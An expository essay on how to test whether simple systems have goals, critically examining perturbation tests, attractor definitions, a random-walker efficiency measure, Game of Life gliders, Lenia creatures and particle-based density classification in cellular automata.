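By this standard, the cell-view sorts control the order of the values but not the clustering. If an experimenter swapped two neighbours in a finished row while the bubble-sort cells were still running, the cells would compare their values and swap back. Scrambling the values that the cells read would make the sort fail. But no cell can read an algotype, so there is no sensing of clusters to block, and even if clustering returned after a disturbance, it would be a goal only in the sense that a spring's resting length is one.

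### Pendulums, magnets and broken bowls

Philosophers ran into the same difficulty with the ball in a bowl. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem and reviews several attempted solutions, most of them based on Nagel's idea that a goal-directed system must have parts or forces that vary independently.

Requiring a goal-directed system to have two independent variables doesn't exclude a pendulum on a rubber band, whose variables are gravity and the temperature that changes the band's length. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes this pendulum, but not one with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes a genuine case of goal-directed behaviour. A mammal's kidneys and muscles together keep its blood at about 90% water, but each responds only to the water, not to the other.

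Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbing and restoring forces in a goal-directed system must come from the way the system is built. A steam engine with a governor to regulate its speed meets this condition, because disconnecting the governor destroys the balance. But a ball in a bowl meets it too, because the ball no longer returns to the bottom if someone smashes the bowl. Bedau attributes the failure of all these attempts to their shared aim of defining goals without any reference to value.

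In Powers's fifth step, the experimenter has to remove the information and leave everything else working. Breaking enough of the system stops almost any behaviour, as smashing the bowl did.

### Goals as attractors

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, defines a goal as an attractor of a system that is far from equilibrium, a condition he takes from physics.

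The attractor part of this definition explains several signs of a goal. The system ends up at the same attractor from anywhere in the basin, which is known as equifinality. It shows persistence because it returns after any push that keeps it within the basin, and plasticity because a basin usually contains many paths to the attractor. The system no longer returns if a push takes it out of the basin, so an experimenter should report how large a push it can recover from as well as whether it recovers.

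The condition "far from equilibrium" excludes the ball in the bowl. A system is far from equilibrium when a continuous flow of energy or matter keeps it from settling into equilibrium. *Goal-directedness*, an earlier encyclopedia entry by Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, explains that a stable system returns to its equilibrium without effort, whereas a goal-directed system must "actively intervene" to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. The ball needs no fuel to stay at the bottom of the bowl, but a heated room drifts towards the outside temperature if the fuel runs out.

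Experimenters can therefore also test a system by cutting off its energy supply. This test excludes springs, pendulums and the magnet, but it still lets in some very simple things. A bath with the tap running and the plug out can settle at a level where water leaves as fast as it arrives. The level returns after someone adds or removes a bucketful, but only while the tap is running. Heylighen and Joslyn could exclude the bath because nothing in it intervenes, but then the flow of energy is no longer what separates goals from other attractors.

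The condition also seems to exclude simulated systems, which is a more serious problem for anyone who studies sorting programs or cellular automata. Lenia's update rule contains no fuel or friction. Cool and colleagues describe its moving patterns as attractors of a deterministic system, which meets half of Heylighen's definition, but the patterns need no fuel to keep going. The computer that runs them is far from equilibrium, since it uses electricity and gives off heat, but it would be just as far from equilibrium while simulating a ball in a bowl. The condition therefore excludes nearly every program if we apply it to the simulated world, and no program if we apply it to the hardware.

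Some researchers would accept the exclusion. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, ground end-directed behaviour in physical processes that reduce entropy locally, and a pattern of numbers does not do this. Heylighen's own work is less strict. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) defines goals, actions and perturbations for purely mathematical reaction networks. Heylighen calls such self-maintaining networks "an abstract model" of the first goal-directed systems, but a model of a goal-directed system need not have goals of its own.

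The networks suggest that a simulation could use a substitute for energy: a resource that patterns have to consume. A programmer could cut it off and see which patterns collapse. Where there is no such resource, blocking the system's sensing is the more useful test, since it depends only on whether information about the variable reaches whatever acts on that variable. The minimal definition of a goal has no energy condition, so simulated systems can meet it with or without such a resource.

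### Comparing a system with a random walker

The tests so far ask whether a system has a goal. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, ask how efficiently it gets there. They first describe a "problem space", which consists of the states the system can be in, the moves available to it, the moves that are impossible, a way of scoring states, and how far ahead the system looks. They then compare two costs of reaching the goal, in time, energy or some other unit:

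*K* = log₁₀ (cost for a random walker / cost for the system)

A system that does no better than chance has a *K* of 0, and each additional unit means it is ten times as efficient.

One of Chis-Ciure and Levin's cases is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food. It covers 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, in about 100 seconds. To estimate the random walker's time, they divide the square of the distance by a coefficient for how fast such cells spread when they move at random, which is 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. This gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, so *K* is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common formula halves the walker's time and lowers *K* to between 1.88 and 2.00. They conclude that the order of magnitude often stays the same despite such changes.

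It no longer holds if the walker has to find something different. Both formulas give roughly the time a walker needs to get 100 micrometres away from its starting point in any direction. Finding one particular patch of food takes much longer. If the patch has a radius of 10 micrometres and lies in the middle of a dish 2 millimetres across, a walker that starts 100 micrometres from the centre needs about 2 million seconds on average, and *K* rises to about 4.3. On an unlimited surface, the average time and *K* are both infinite, even though the amoeba behaves the same way in every case.

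A system without a goal can also score high. A silica bead one micrometre across sinks 100 micrometres through water in about three minutes. The first formula gives about six and a half hours for random jostling alone to move it that far. The bead's *K* is therefore about 2.1, almost the same as the amoeba's.

If gravity counts as part of the surroundings, a fair random walker should sink too, which brings the bead's *K* down to zero. Chis-Ciure and Levin require the walker to face the same constraints as the system, and they say that *K* is "only as good as the null model". But the analyst then has to decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its surroundings before calculating anything. For the amoeba, the best null model is the same cell in the same dish when it can't sense the trail, which is Powers's fifth step again. Chis-Ciure and Levin's estimate is fairly close to this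 because its spreading coefficient comes from tracking real cells.

### The flatworm and the ten genes

In another case, experimenters put planarian flatworms in a solution of barium chloride. Most of the worms lost their heads within three days, and by day 37 they had grown new heads that tolerated barium. About 2,700 gene transcripts differed in activity between the new heads and normal ones.

Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to change just ten of these 2,700 genes together. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need 1.9 × 10²⁰ years to try them all. The worm took 37 days, so *K* is about 21. Chis-Ciure and Levin call this null model very conservative, partly because it searches only among genes known to respond.

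But nearly all of the score comes from the number ten. Keeping their other assumptions and changing only that number gives these results:

| Genes that must change together | Time to try every combination | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 hours | −1.5 |
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |

Although 2,700 transcripts changed, we can't infer from this how many needed to change. If two genes were enough, the worm did about as well as chance. The low scores slightly understate the worm's performance, because its 37 days include the time it took to grow a head.

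The random walker also gains nothing from being partly right. Suppose instead that each of the ten changes helped a little by itself, and that the cells kept and shared whatever helped. Then 100,000 cells could try all 2,700 single changes in one round and find the full set in ten rounds, or about 12 days. This simple trial and error is no longer a blind search, but it needs no insight into the problem.

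*Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the flatworms had no time for trial and error and must have used some shortcut, since their ancestors never encountered barium in the wild. The argument about time holds only if many genes had to change at once and partial solutions were useless. The worms may also have been responding to an effect of barium rather than to barium itself. Barium blocks potassium channels, which disrupts the electrical state of cells, and flatworms may well have an older response to that kind of disruption. In that case, most of the solution evolved long before the experiment.

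*K* also depends heavily on the size of the problem space, although Chis-Ciure and Levin say that the comparison with a random walker corrects for the difficulty of the task. A walker that swapped random neighbours would need about 10¹⁵⁸ swaps to sort a row of 100 different numbers. Bubble sort, which takes only a few lines of code, needs about 2,450. Its *K* is therefore about 155, which puts it more than 130 orders of magnitude ahead of the flatworm.

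Interfering with the flatworms provides better evidence for a goal. A drug that inhibits one type of ion channel, TRPM, removes the acquired tolerance, so the experimenters have found at least part of the action that opposes the disturbance. The action also stops when it is no longer needed. After 30 days in fresh water, the worms lose their tolerance, and a second dose of barium destroys their heads within 24 hours. To complete Powers's test, an experimenter would have to leave the barium and the TRPM channels in place, stop the cells from detecting the damage, and see whether they still adapted.

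## Mapping every response of a pattern in a cellular automaton

In a small enough artificial world, experimenters can test every possible disturbance, whereas on a flatworm they can test only a few, and the ones they leave out might lead to different conclusions. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer tested them all on the glider, the simplest pattern that travels across the grid in Conway's Game of Life, in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014). Cool and colleagues later mapped some of the responses of moving patterns in Lenia, where a complete search is impossible.

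### Every possible surrounding of a glider

A glider has five live cells in a three-by-three block. Every four steps it returns to its original shape, shifted one cell diagonally. It alternates between two shapes, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket. Each shape can face four ways and has a mirror image, so a glider has 16 possible states. Beer also counts the dead cells that touch the live ones as part of the glider, because its next shape forms properly only if they are dead.

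Another 24 cells lie just outside, and they can be live or dead in 2²⁴ (16,777,216) combinations. Beer put a wedge in the middle of each combination, left the rest of the grid empty, ran the rule for one step and checked whether a glider was still there. He then did the same for the rocket. He didn't need to test the other 14 states, because they are rotations and reflections of these two.

Almost every combination destroys the glider. The wedge survives 72,440 of them (0.43%) and the rocket 22,496 (0.13%), and the survivors respond in five ways:

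| Shape | Response after one step | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | carries on as if undisturbed | 8,320 |
| Wedge | keeps its direction but skips the rocket stage | 21,112 |
| Wedge | reverses direction | 43,008 |
| Rocket | carries on as if undisturbed | 15,456 |
| Rocket | turns through a right angle | 7,040 |

Beer calls this set of survivable encounters the glider's cognitive domain. The term comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who used it for all the interactions a system can have without losing its identity. They held that a system can register a difference in its surroundings only if the difference changes the system without destroying it. The term does not imply that a glider thinks. Beer concedes that this use of "cognitive" is unusual and offers "domain of interactions" as a more neutral name.

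The counts can also be worked out by reasoning. For example, 8,192 combinations turn a wedge into a rocket heading the other way in one particular position (the remaining 34,816 reversals produce a rocket in a different position). For this to happen, one dead cell has to stay dead, but it has three live neighbours inside the glider, which would bring it to life. A fourth live neighbour prevents this, so one particular cell outside the glider must be live. Similar arguments show that six other cells must be dead and that another six can take only four of their 64 joint patterns. The remaining 11 cells can be live or dead, which gives 4 × 2¹¹ = 8,192 combinations.

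### Turning round without escaping

These figures cover a single step. When Beer let the surroundings keep changing under the same rule, only 4,458 of the 72,440 surviving wedges got through the second step, and 2,241 lasted beyond the tenth.

Of the 43,008 combinations that make a wedge reverse, at most 2,241 can be among the lasting survivors, so at least 94% of reversals end in the glider's destruction within about ten steps. A wedge that reverses when it meets live cells can look like it is backing away from danger, even though the glider rarely survives. Because the map is complete, it includes the number of these failures, which a collection of only striking escapes would have missed.

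### How Lenia works

Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, replaced the live and dead cells of the Game of Life with cells that can take any value from 0 to 1. Each step has three parts:

1. The program works out a potential *U* for every cell, which is a weighted average of the cells around it. The weights, known as the kernel, form a soft ring that is strongest halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood.
2. The potential determines the cell's growth, *G*, which lies between −1 and +1.
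3. The program adds a small fraction of the growth, typically a tenth, to the cell's value. It then cuts off anything below 0 or above 1.

One common formula for growth is

*G*(*U*) = 2 exp(−(*U* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²) − 1

Growth is highest when the potential equals *μ*, and *σ* sets how quickly growth falls as the potential moves away from *μ*. Orbium, the best-known Lenia creature, occurs at *μ* = 0.15 and *σ* = 0.016. With these settings, a cell's value rises only if its potential is between about 0.131 and 0.169. If the cell's value is 0.5, a potential of 0.15 raises it to 0.6 and a potential of 0.2 lowers it to about 0.4.

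An Orbium is a rounded blob that moves in a straight line. It moves forward because growth is positive along its front edge and negative along its back edge (Gupta, 2026, *Collision-based logic in Lenia and its composition boundary*).

### Hiding parts of the grid

When a cell's kernel overlaps a region that Cool and colleagues have hidden, the program leaves out the hidden cells and scales up the remaining weights so that they still add up to one.

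They put four moving creatures into ten environments with hidden regions, started them at 360 different headings and ran the simulations for 2,000 steps. They judged whether a creature had recovered from a disturbance by measuring how much its shape differed from its undisturbed shape. This measure excludes position and heading, so a creature that has only turned counts as the same creature.

In a second experiment they hid one small patch of a creature's body at a time, until they had covered every pixel. For each patch they recorded whether the creature survived, how long it took to recover, how distorted it became and how much its heading changed. The two experiments gave these results:

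| Creature | Response to hidden regions | Effect of hiding patches of its body |
|---|---|---|
| Orbium | turns and goes around them | zones that make it turn shield a lethal core |
| K4s | collapses, re-forms and leaves in the opposite direction | similar to Orbium |
| K6s | skirts along their edges | no patch is lethal at the size tested |
| S1s | dies | the lethal zone is at the front, and turning is weak |

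Cool and colleagues use the term "agnosiophobia", roughly a fear of not knowing, for the tendency to turn away. They found that the creature made large turns only when it became badly distorted and recovered slowly, and that the patches that caused these turns lay next to the lethal ones.

The result for K4s depends on what counts as survival. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, treat a glider as gone as soon as anything disrupts its organisation, and note that the map would change if they let it fall apart and re-form. By their standard, K4s dies at the hidden region and a new creature comes out. Cool and colleagues count this as a recovery because they compare shapes after the disturbance has ended.

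### A free heading

Cool and colleagues explain this by noting that Lenia's rule has no preferred direction. An Orbium travelling north is as stable as one travelling east, so nothing pulls it back to its old heading after a disturbance. They therefore call heading a free variable, meaning one that can change while the creature stays within its attractor.

The creature needs both a free heading and a disturbance that changes that heading before killing it. S1s has a free heading too, but still dies. Cool and colleagues explain this using the basin of attraction. After a mild disturbance, the creature is still well inside the basin and soon regains its shape, with its heading almost unchanged. A stronger disturbance pushes it close to the edge, and it returns by a long, distorted route that may leave it facing another way. Beyond the edge, it dies or becomes something else. A hidden region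 reaches Orbium's turning zones before its lethal core, which gives the creature time to turn, whereas in S1s it reaches the lethal zone first.

Cool and colleagues call this partial equifinality, because the creatures return to the same shape from many disturbed states but their final heading depends on the disturbance.

Gupta provides independent evidence that an Orbium's heading is free to vary. After an Orbium collided with another, its new heading varied with how far off-centre the two had met, with a standard deviation of 8 to 14 degrees. On one route, the landing points were spread about 16 pixels from their average after 70 pixels of travel, and nothing corrected the drift.

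The link between turning and nearly dying has less support because it comes mainly from Orbium and K4s. K6s also avoids hidden regions, but it has no lethal zones at the size tested. Cool and colleagues say this is why it never turns sharply. That explanation fits their account, but the K6s result also means that a creature can avoid a region without coming near the edge of its basin. Large turns could hardly be quick in any case, because a cell can change by at most a tenth per step with the usual step size, and a creature needs time to rebuild itself facing another way.

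### Missing information or false information?

A Lenia cell's potential must always be a number, so the cell cannot represent "unknown", whereas a person behind a cardboard strip knows that the bar of light is out of sight. By scaling up the visible weights, the program in effect fills the hidden part of the neighbourhood with the average of the visible part. If the hidden cells are actually empty, the program treats them as if they contained matter.

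Orbium's growth formula shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that the hidden cells are empty, and take two cells whose true potentials are 0.15 and 0.12:

| Share of kernel weight hidden | Growth, true potential 0.15 | Growth, true potential 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.00 | −0.66 |
| 5% | +0.77 | −0.33 |
| 10% | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| 20% | −0.87 | +1.00 |

Hiding a fifth of the kernel makes the first cell shrink when it should grow and the second grow when it should shrink. The mask therefore physically disturbs the creature, as an uneven surface disturbs a rolling ball. Because the mask stops growth in some places and starts it in others, we cannot tell from the formula alone which way the creature will turn.

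The last step of Powers's test therefore can't be carried out in Lenia. The potential is both what a cell senses and what makes it grow, so, as with the spring, the experimenter can't block one without affecting the other.

An experimenter could separate missing information from false information by using a second mask that counts hidden cells as empty. Both masks would withhold the same information, but if the region ahead was empty, the second would give every cell the correct potential until part of the creature entered the region. If Orbium turned earlier or more sharply at the first mask than at the second, the difference would be a reaction to matter that wasn't there, and "fear of not knowing" would be the wrong name for it.

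Orbium also turns when nothing is hidden. Chan had already listed deflection as a possible result when two Orbium collide. In Gupta's simulations of head-on meetings, both survived in 88 of 200 combinations of offset and timing. In the others, they missed each other, merged or destroyed each other. Orbium evidently deflects in response to several kinds of disturbance, and lack of information may be just one of them.

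### Avoidance as a by-product

Nishiura, Teramoto and colleagues (2007) provide a null model from physics in *Dynamics of traveling pulses in heterogeneous media*. They simulated pulses travelling along a line through substances that react and spread, and changed one property of the medium over a short stretch. Depending on the size of the change, a pulse passed through the stretch, bounced back or got stuck. They reproduced the main behaviours with a few ordinary differential equations, without assuming that the pulse had a goal.

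Whether a pulse rebounded depended on the size of the change as well as on whether the change was bad for it. A moderate change that would slow a pulse down made it rebound, but a larger one trapped it. Among changes that would speed it up, moderate ones trapped it and larger ones made it rebound. An observer who had tried only moderate changes could easily have concluded that pulses avoid bad surroundings and settle in good ones. Cool and colleagues tested one kind of mask and mapped the body with one size of patch. Varying the strength of the mask would show whether the creatures' turning follows the harm any more closely than the pulses' rebounds do.

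Even random turning would produce some apparent avoidance, because creatures that turned into a lethal region would die there, leaving the survivors outside. The direction of the first turn is therefore better evidence than where the creatures finish. Cool and colleagues report that creatures tend to turn away from the side that the mask disturbs, which random turning does not explain. They add that a creature's dynamics could equally have turned it towards the mask.

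It still doesn't make avoidance a goal. The creatures' shape counts as a goal in the minimal sense because they regain it after many disturbances, but nothing restores their heading, so heading doesn't count. An Orbium in the open will move straight toward a hidden region until its kernels overlap the region's edge, because Lenia's rule updates each cell using only what lies within its kernel. Nobody has shown that a creature returns to any particular distance from a hidden region after an experimenter moves it closer.

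Cool and colleagues largely accept this. They attribute the avoidance to the same dynamics that maintain the creature's shape, and suggest that keeping its shape is the more fundamental goal. But they also say the creatures take advantage of their freedom to turn, which implies that turning helps them survive. That is plausible for Orbium, though the glider's reversals show that turning does not always help.

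The rule treats left and right alike, so a perfectly symmetrical creature heading for the exact middle of a symmetrical region cannot turn to either side. Comparing these encounters with slightly off-centre ones could test whether turning aside saves creatures. If it does, they should die more often in the exactly centred encounters.

### Four creatures out of hundreds

Chan's catalogue has more than 400 species in 18 families, so the study covers less than 1% of that number. Cool and colleagues chose creatures that move without oscillating, so their results can't be used to estimate how common avoidance is in Lenia as a whole. Even if they had drawn the four at random, finding avoidance in three would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 99%. We can learn a lot about these four creatures from the thousands of combinations of environment and heading, but very little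 about the other creatures in Lenia.

Orbium is a particularly poor guide to the others. Gupta notes that only Orbium's family, of the 18, survives collisions, while members of the other families lose their organisation. The catalogue is also a biased sample, because Chan and others built it partly by hand, keeping patterns that survived, stayed stable, looked attractive or were new. A pattern kept for its stability is more likely than most to regain its shape after a disturbance, though nobody selected the patterns for avoiding hidden regions.

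A fair sample seems hard to draw at present. *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space* (Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) lists as open questions what counts as one of these self-maintaining patterns, how to detect them automatically and which settings produce them. Cool and colleagues likewise can't yet predict from a set of rules whether its creatures will turn away. The four cases do establish that avoidance can arise in Lenia without being designed, and that the ability to move doesn't guarantee it.

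### Why complete maps stop at the glider

Beer's method runs out almost immediately, even in the Game of Life. Cells outside the nearest 24 can affect the glider a step or two later, so a map of longer encounters has to include them. Each further ring adds more cells, and each added cell doubles the number of combinations:

| Rings around the glider | Cells | Combinations | Time at a billion per second |
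|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 0.02 seconds |
| 2 | 56 | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 96 | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 trillion years |

One way round this is to use a small grid. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) mapped the glider and its environment together and worked out all the possible "lives" of a glider, but only for sufficiently small grids.

Another way is to derive the map from how the glider maintains itself. Beer and colleagues described the glider as a closed network of 352 local processes, such as a cell coming alive or staying dead, with 5,912 links showing which processes make others possible. From this network they recovered the map Beer had found by trying every case. They could also calculate how many of the 2⁷⁸ arrangements of the glider's area and its two nearest rings contain a glider that will survive the next step, without running them all.

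They do not yet know how to extend this to Lenia, where the processes form a continuum, so there are no separate ones to link together. Trying every case in Lenia is infeasible. Gupta's starting pattern for an Orbium fits in a square of 20 by 20 cells, which would have about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible states even if each cell could only be on or off.

Hiding one patch at a time is practical because the number of runs grows only with the number of positions. A square of that size needs 400 runs if the patch is centred on each cell in turn, and 79,800 for two patches at once. But the single-patch map can miss categories of behaviour. In Beer's complete map, every response that changes the glider's behaviour without destroying it requires live cells in at least two separate places. An experimenter who disturbed the glider with one small patch of live cells at a time would see it continue unchanged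 or be destroyed, but would never see it turn.

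## Filtering cellular automata to reveal structures that carry out a task

Beer could map the glider's responses because he already knew what a glider was. In most cellular automata the moving objects aren't known in advance, so an experimenter has to find one before disturbing it. A set of methods called computational mechanics finds these objects by working out what the background looks like and erasing it, which leaves only what doesn't fit the background.

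### Erasing the background

The easiest automata to filter are the elementary ones. They have a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, which researchers refer to by number. Under rule 18, a cell becomes 1 if it is 0 and exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise it becomes 0. When each new row is drawn below the last, the pattern looks like random speckle.

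*The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, describes the underlying order. Most of the row consists of stretches in which every other cell is fixed at 0 and the cells in between can be 0 or 1. The rule preserves this pattern. A free cell has a 0 on both sides, so it becomes 0. A fixed 0 becomes 1 or stays 0, depending on the free cells next to it. The fixed and free cells therefore swap places at each step. A regular domain is a pattern like this one, which can occur anywhere in the row and which the rule always preserves.

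Inside a domain, all the 1s are on free cells, so the number of 0s between one 1 and the next is always odd. An even number, as in 1001 or 11, marks a place where two stretches of the domain are misaligned. A filter that colours the domain white and these places black removes the speckle and leaves a few wandering lines, which Crutchfield and colleagues call particles. They move like random walkers, although the rule is deterministic, and when two meet, both vanish.

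The domain passes a simple disturbance test, but a null model of random walkers can explain the repair. Changing one fixed 0 to a 1 creates two particles, one on each side, and the row is in order again once they have met and vanished. Two random walkers on a line will also meet eventually.

### Scoring cells by the futures they predict

A filter made for rule 18 does not work for rule 110, whose background repeats every 14 cells and every 7 steps. *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues, 2005) describes a measure, local statistical complexity, intended to filter automata without anyone studying the background first. Calculating it requires only a recording of the automaton, not its rule.

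It uses light cones, a term from physics. A cell's past light cone contains every earlier cell that could have influenced it, and its future light cone contains every later cell that it could influence. In an elementary automaton, influence travels at most one cell per step, so a past cone that goes back three steps contains 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 cells. The algorithm has four steps:

1. At a given moment, record the contents of every cell's past cone and future cone.
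2. For each past that occurs, count how often each future follows it.
3. Take the pasts in random order. Put each one in the first group that has similar futures, as judged by a statistical test, or start a new group if there is none.
4. Find the share *p* of cells that belong to each group, and give every cell in the group a score of −log₂ *p*.

A cell scores 1 if its group contains half of all cells, and about 10 if its group contains only one in a thousand. Every cell on a blank grid scores 0, because there is only one group. In pure noise, every past leads to the same mixture of futures, so every cell again scores 0 and disorder alone does not produce high scores.

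With the same settings, the filter revealed the particles of both rule 110 and rule 54, which have different backgrounds. In rule 54 it also showed particles that are hard to see by eye, where the background only shifts in phase. Rules 22 and 146 look equally disordered, but the filter found walls between domains in rule 146.

Researchers still have to choose how far the cones reach. Two steps were often enough for elementary automata, but rule 41 needed a past cone of five steps. The score also measures only how rare a cell's situation is, and a rare structure may have no important effect. It is easier to test whether particles do anything useful in an automaton that has a task.

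### A majority vote without a counter

Crutchfield and colleagues used a task called density classification. A ring of 149 cells starts with a mixture of 0s and 1s. If more than half are 1, every cell has to become 1 within 298 steps, and if fewer than half are, every cell has to become 0. This is easy for a program that can count all the cells, but here each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of the three neighbours on either side.

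The obvious rule, in which each cell takes the majority value of the seven cells in its neighbourhood, never succeeded in the tests. It soon produces blocks of 1s next to blocks of 0s, and neither can displace the other. No single rule of this type can classify every row of every length correctly. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* gives a perfect method that runs rule 184 for the first half of the time and rule 232 for the second. However, something outside the automaton has to keep time and switch the rules.

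A rule for seven-cell neighbourhoods is a table with 128 entries, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. Crutchfield and colleagues searched them with a genetic algorithm. It began with 100 random tables, kept the 20 that classified the most rows correctly, and recombined and mutated these to make the next generation. They ran it 300 times, for 100 generations each, and every run ended with one of three strategies. The accuracies below are for one example of each, on random rows in which 0s and 1s are nearly balanced:

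| Strategy | Runs | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the same answer | 11 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Expand large blocks | 280 | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Particles | 9 | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

The block-expanding rule in the table fills the row with 1s unless the row contains at least eight adjacent 0s, in which case the 0s spread everywhere. Such a block is more likely when most cells are 0, so the rule does better than guessing. But in a long row, a block of eight will probably appear by chance whichever value is in the majority. During the search, which included many easier rows, such rules typically scored about 90%. Anyone who saw only that score could have believed that the rules compared the numbers of 0s and 1s.

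### How collisions settle the vote

The best particle rule has three domains: all 0s (white), all 1s (black) and a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s. A boundary with black on the left and white on the right stays still. When white is on the left and black is on the right, a checkerboard forms between them and spreads one cell per step in each direction.

Suppose the ring has settled into one white block of 80 cells and one black block of 69. The checkerboard takes one cell from each block at every step, so the difference between them stays at 11. After 69 steps the black block is gone and 11 white cells remain. One edge of the checkerboard then hits the stationary boundary, and the collision produces a new edge that moves back across the checkerboard at three cells per step, leaving white behind it. The checkerboard is now 138 cells wide, and its other edge is moving away at one cell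 per step. The new edge therefore gains two cells per step and catches up after another 69 steps, leaving every cell at 0, the correct result.

This process compares the sizes of the two blocks without counting cells. The two edges of the checkerboard start together and move at the same speed, so the first to reach a stationary boundary has crossed the smaller block. In a real row, many such comparisons happen at once, and the structures that remain go on to larger ones.

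The automaton can still give the wrong answer. Before any particles form, the cells spend a few steps settling into blocks, which can turn a narrow majority into a minority. In one row, 48% of the cells started as 1s, but the black blocks that formed covered 65 cells and the white blocks 44. The particle interactions correctly identified the larger total, so the final answer was wrong. Errors can also arise when small blocks are cut off inside larger ones of the opposite colour, which happens more often as the row gets longer.

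### Checking that the particles do the work

It is easy to tell a convincing story about a picture of colliding lines. To test theirs, Crutchfield and colleagues worked with Wim Hordijk on a model that contained no cells at all, only particles. They gave it each particle's speed, the result of each collision and how often each type of particle occurred once the row had settled. They then compared its accuracy with that of the best rule, which arose in generation 64, and five of its ancestors:

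| Generation | Accuracy of the automaton | Accuracy of the particle model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 13 | 51.3% | 52.4% |
| 17 | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| 18 | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| 33 | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| 64 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The largest error, in generation 18, came mainly from a long-lived temporary pattern that the model did not include. The match is between averages, so it doesn't prove that the model and the automaton fail on the same rows. But particles explain some individual failures. A rule from another run misclassified a row that had settled into 85 black cells and 64 white ones. In that rule, the edge crossing the black block gained one cell per step on the boundary ahead of it, while the edge crossing the white block gained only half a cell. The black block was therefore cut off first, even though it was larger.

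The most direct test was to stop a checkerboard from spreading by changing the two entries, out of 128 in the table, that keep it going. In generation 17 this reduced accuracy from 59.5% to 54%, removing more than half of the rule's advantage over guessing. In generation 8 it made no difference, because the rule filled nearly every row with 1s even though checkerboards already appeared in some rows.

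In generation 8, the checkerboard was unprescribed behaviour that did nothing for the task, but within ten generations selection had given it a function. Biologists call this an exaptation, a trait that arises without a function and later acquires one. A filter would have shown the checkerboard in both generations, but only the change to the rule revealed that it mattered in just the later one.

### From the rule to the structure

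Filters work backwards from a recording, whereas Pita (2026), in *How Local Rules Generate Emergent Structure in Cellular Automata*, starts from the rule table and identifies which inputs each result depends on. Under rule 18, a cell with a 0 on both sides becomes 0 whatever its own value, and a cell that is 1 becomes 0 whatever its neighbours are. Irrelevant inputs like these can let adjacent cells update independently. Pita finds that in rule 18 the independent cells form a sequence that repeats along the row and sustains itself from one step to the next, producing the domain.

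Rule 30 looks just as random as rule 18, but nobody has found a domain in it, and Pita's analysis finds no self-sustaining sequence of this kind. One difference is that in rule 30's table, changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the result.

The 256 elementary rules reduce to 88 if mirror images and versions with 0 and 1 exchanged count as the same. For each of the 88, Pita counted the local arrangements in which adjacent cells cannot be coupled. The count had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how common lasting regions of independent cells were when the rules ran. It could therefore help researchers choose which automata to examine before running any. The count predicts where cells are independent, but not whether the resulting structures do anything. Pita also did not test the density rules, which have seven-cell neighbourhoods.

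The one-dimensional automata that Levin mentioned on the Lex Fridman Podcast in late 2025 may be a further example. He said only that they were "doing some weird stuff", without specifying their rule or behaviour, and promised more work on very simple systems within a year. No paper on them seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Levin Lab's list of 2026 preprints includes one on neural cellular automata, but those use a neural network as their update rule, which makes them far more complicated.

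### Structures that something else holds in place

Shalizi and colleagues also built a filter that does disturb the automaton. It changes a small patch of cells, runs the rule forward and measures how much of the grid ends up different. They call this measure local sensitivity, and it often doesn't match the complexity score. In rule 146, the walls between domains have high complexity but low sensitivity, because what happens inside the domains determines where the walls go.

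They found the same in a two-dimensional automaton whose cells cycle through four colours and form rotating spirals. The boundaries between spirals stand out on the complexity map, but waves from the spirals' centres soon erase a disturbance there. An experimenter who disturbed only a boundary would see it recover and might attribute a goal to it. Because the spirals on either side restore the boundary, a fair test has to disturb the surroundings too.

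The particles help carry out the density task, but they don't hold anything steady either. In the example with 80 white and 69 black cells, 50 white and 39 black are left after 30 steps. If an experimenter then turns the six white cells next to the stationary boundary black, 44 white and 45 black are left, and the boundary stays in its new place because nothing pushes it back. The row ends up all black (1s), although most of its cells started white (0s). The automaton can't correct the mistake because it keeps no other record of the original majority. Its cells do still all end up in the same state, but the block-expanding rules also achieve this, without comparing the two sides.

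## Testing models of gene networks for learning and memory

The density automaton kept no lasting record of how it started. Psychologists can test whether an animal keeps a record of its past without looking inside the animal, by giving it an experience and checking whether it later reacts differently. Levin and his colleagues have applied the same tests to models of gene networks, which are sets of equations.

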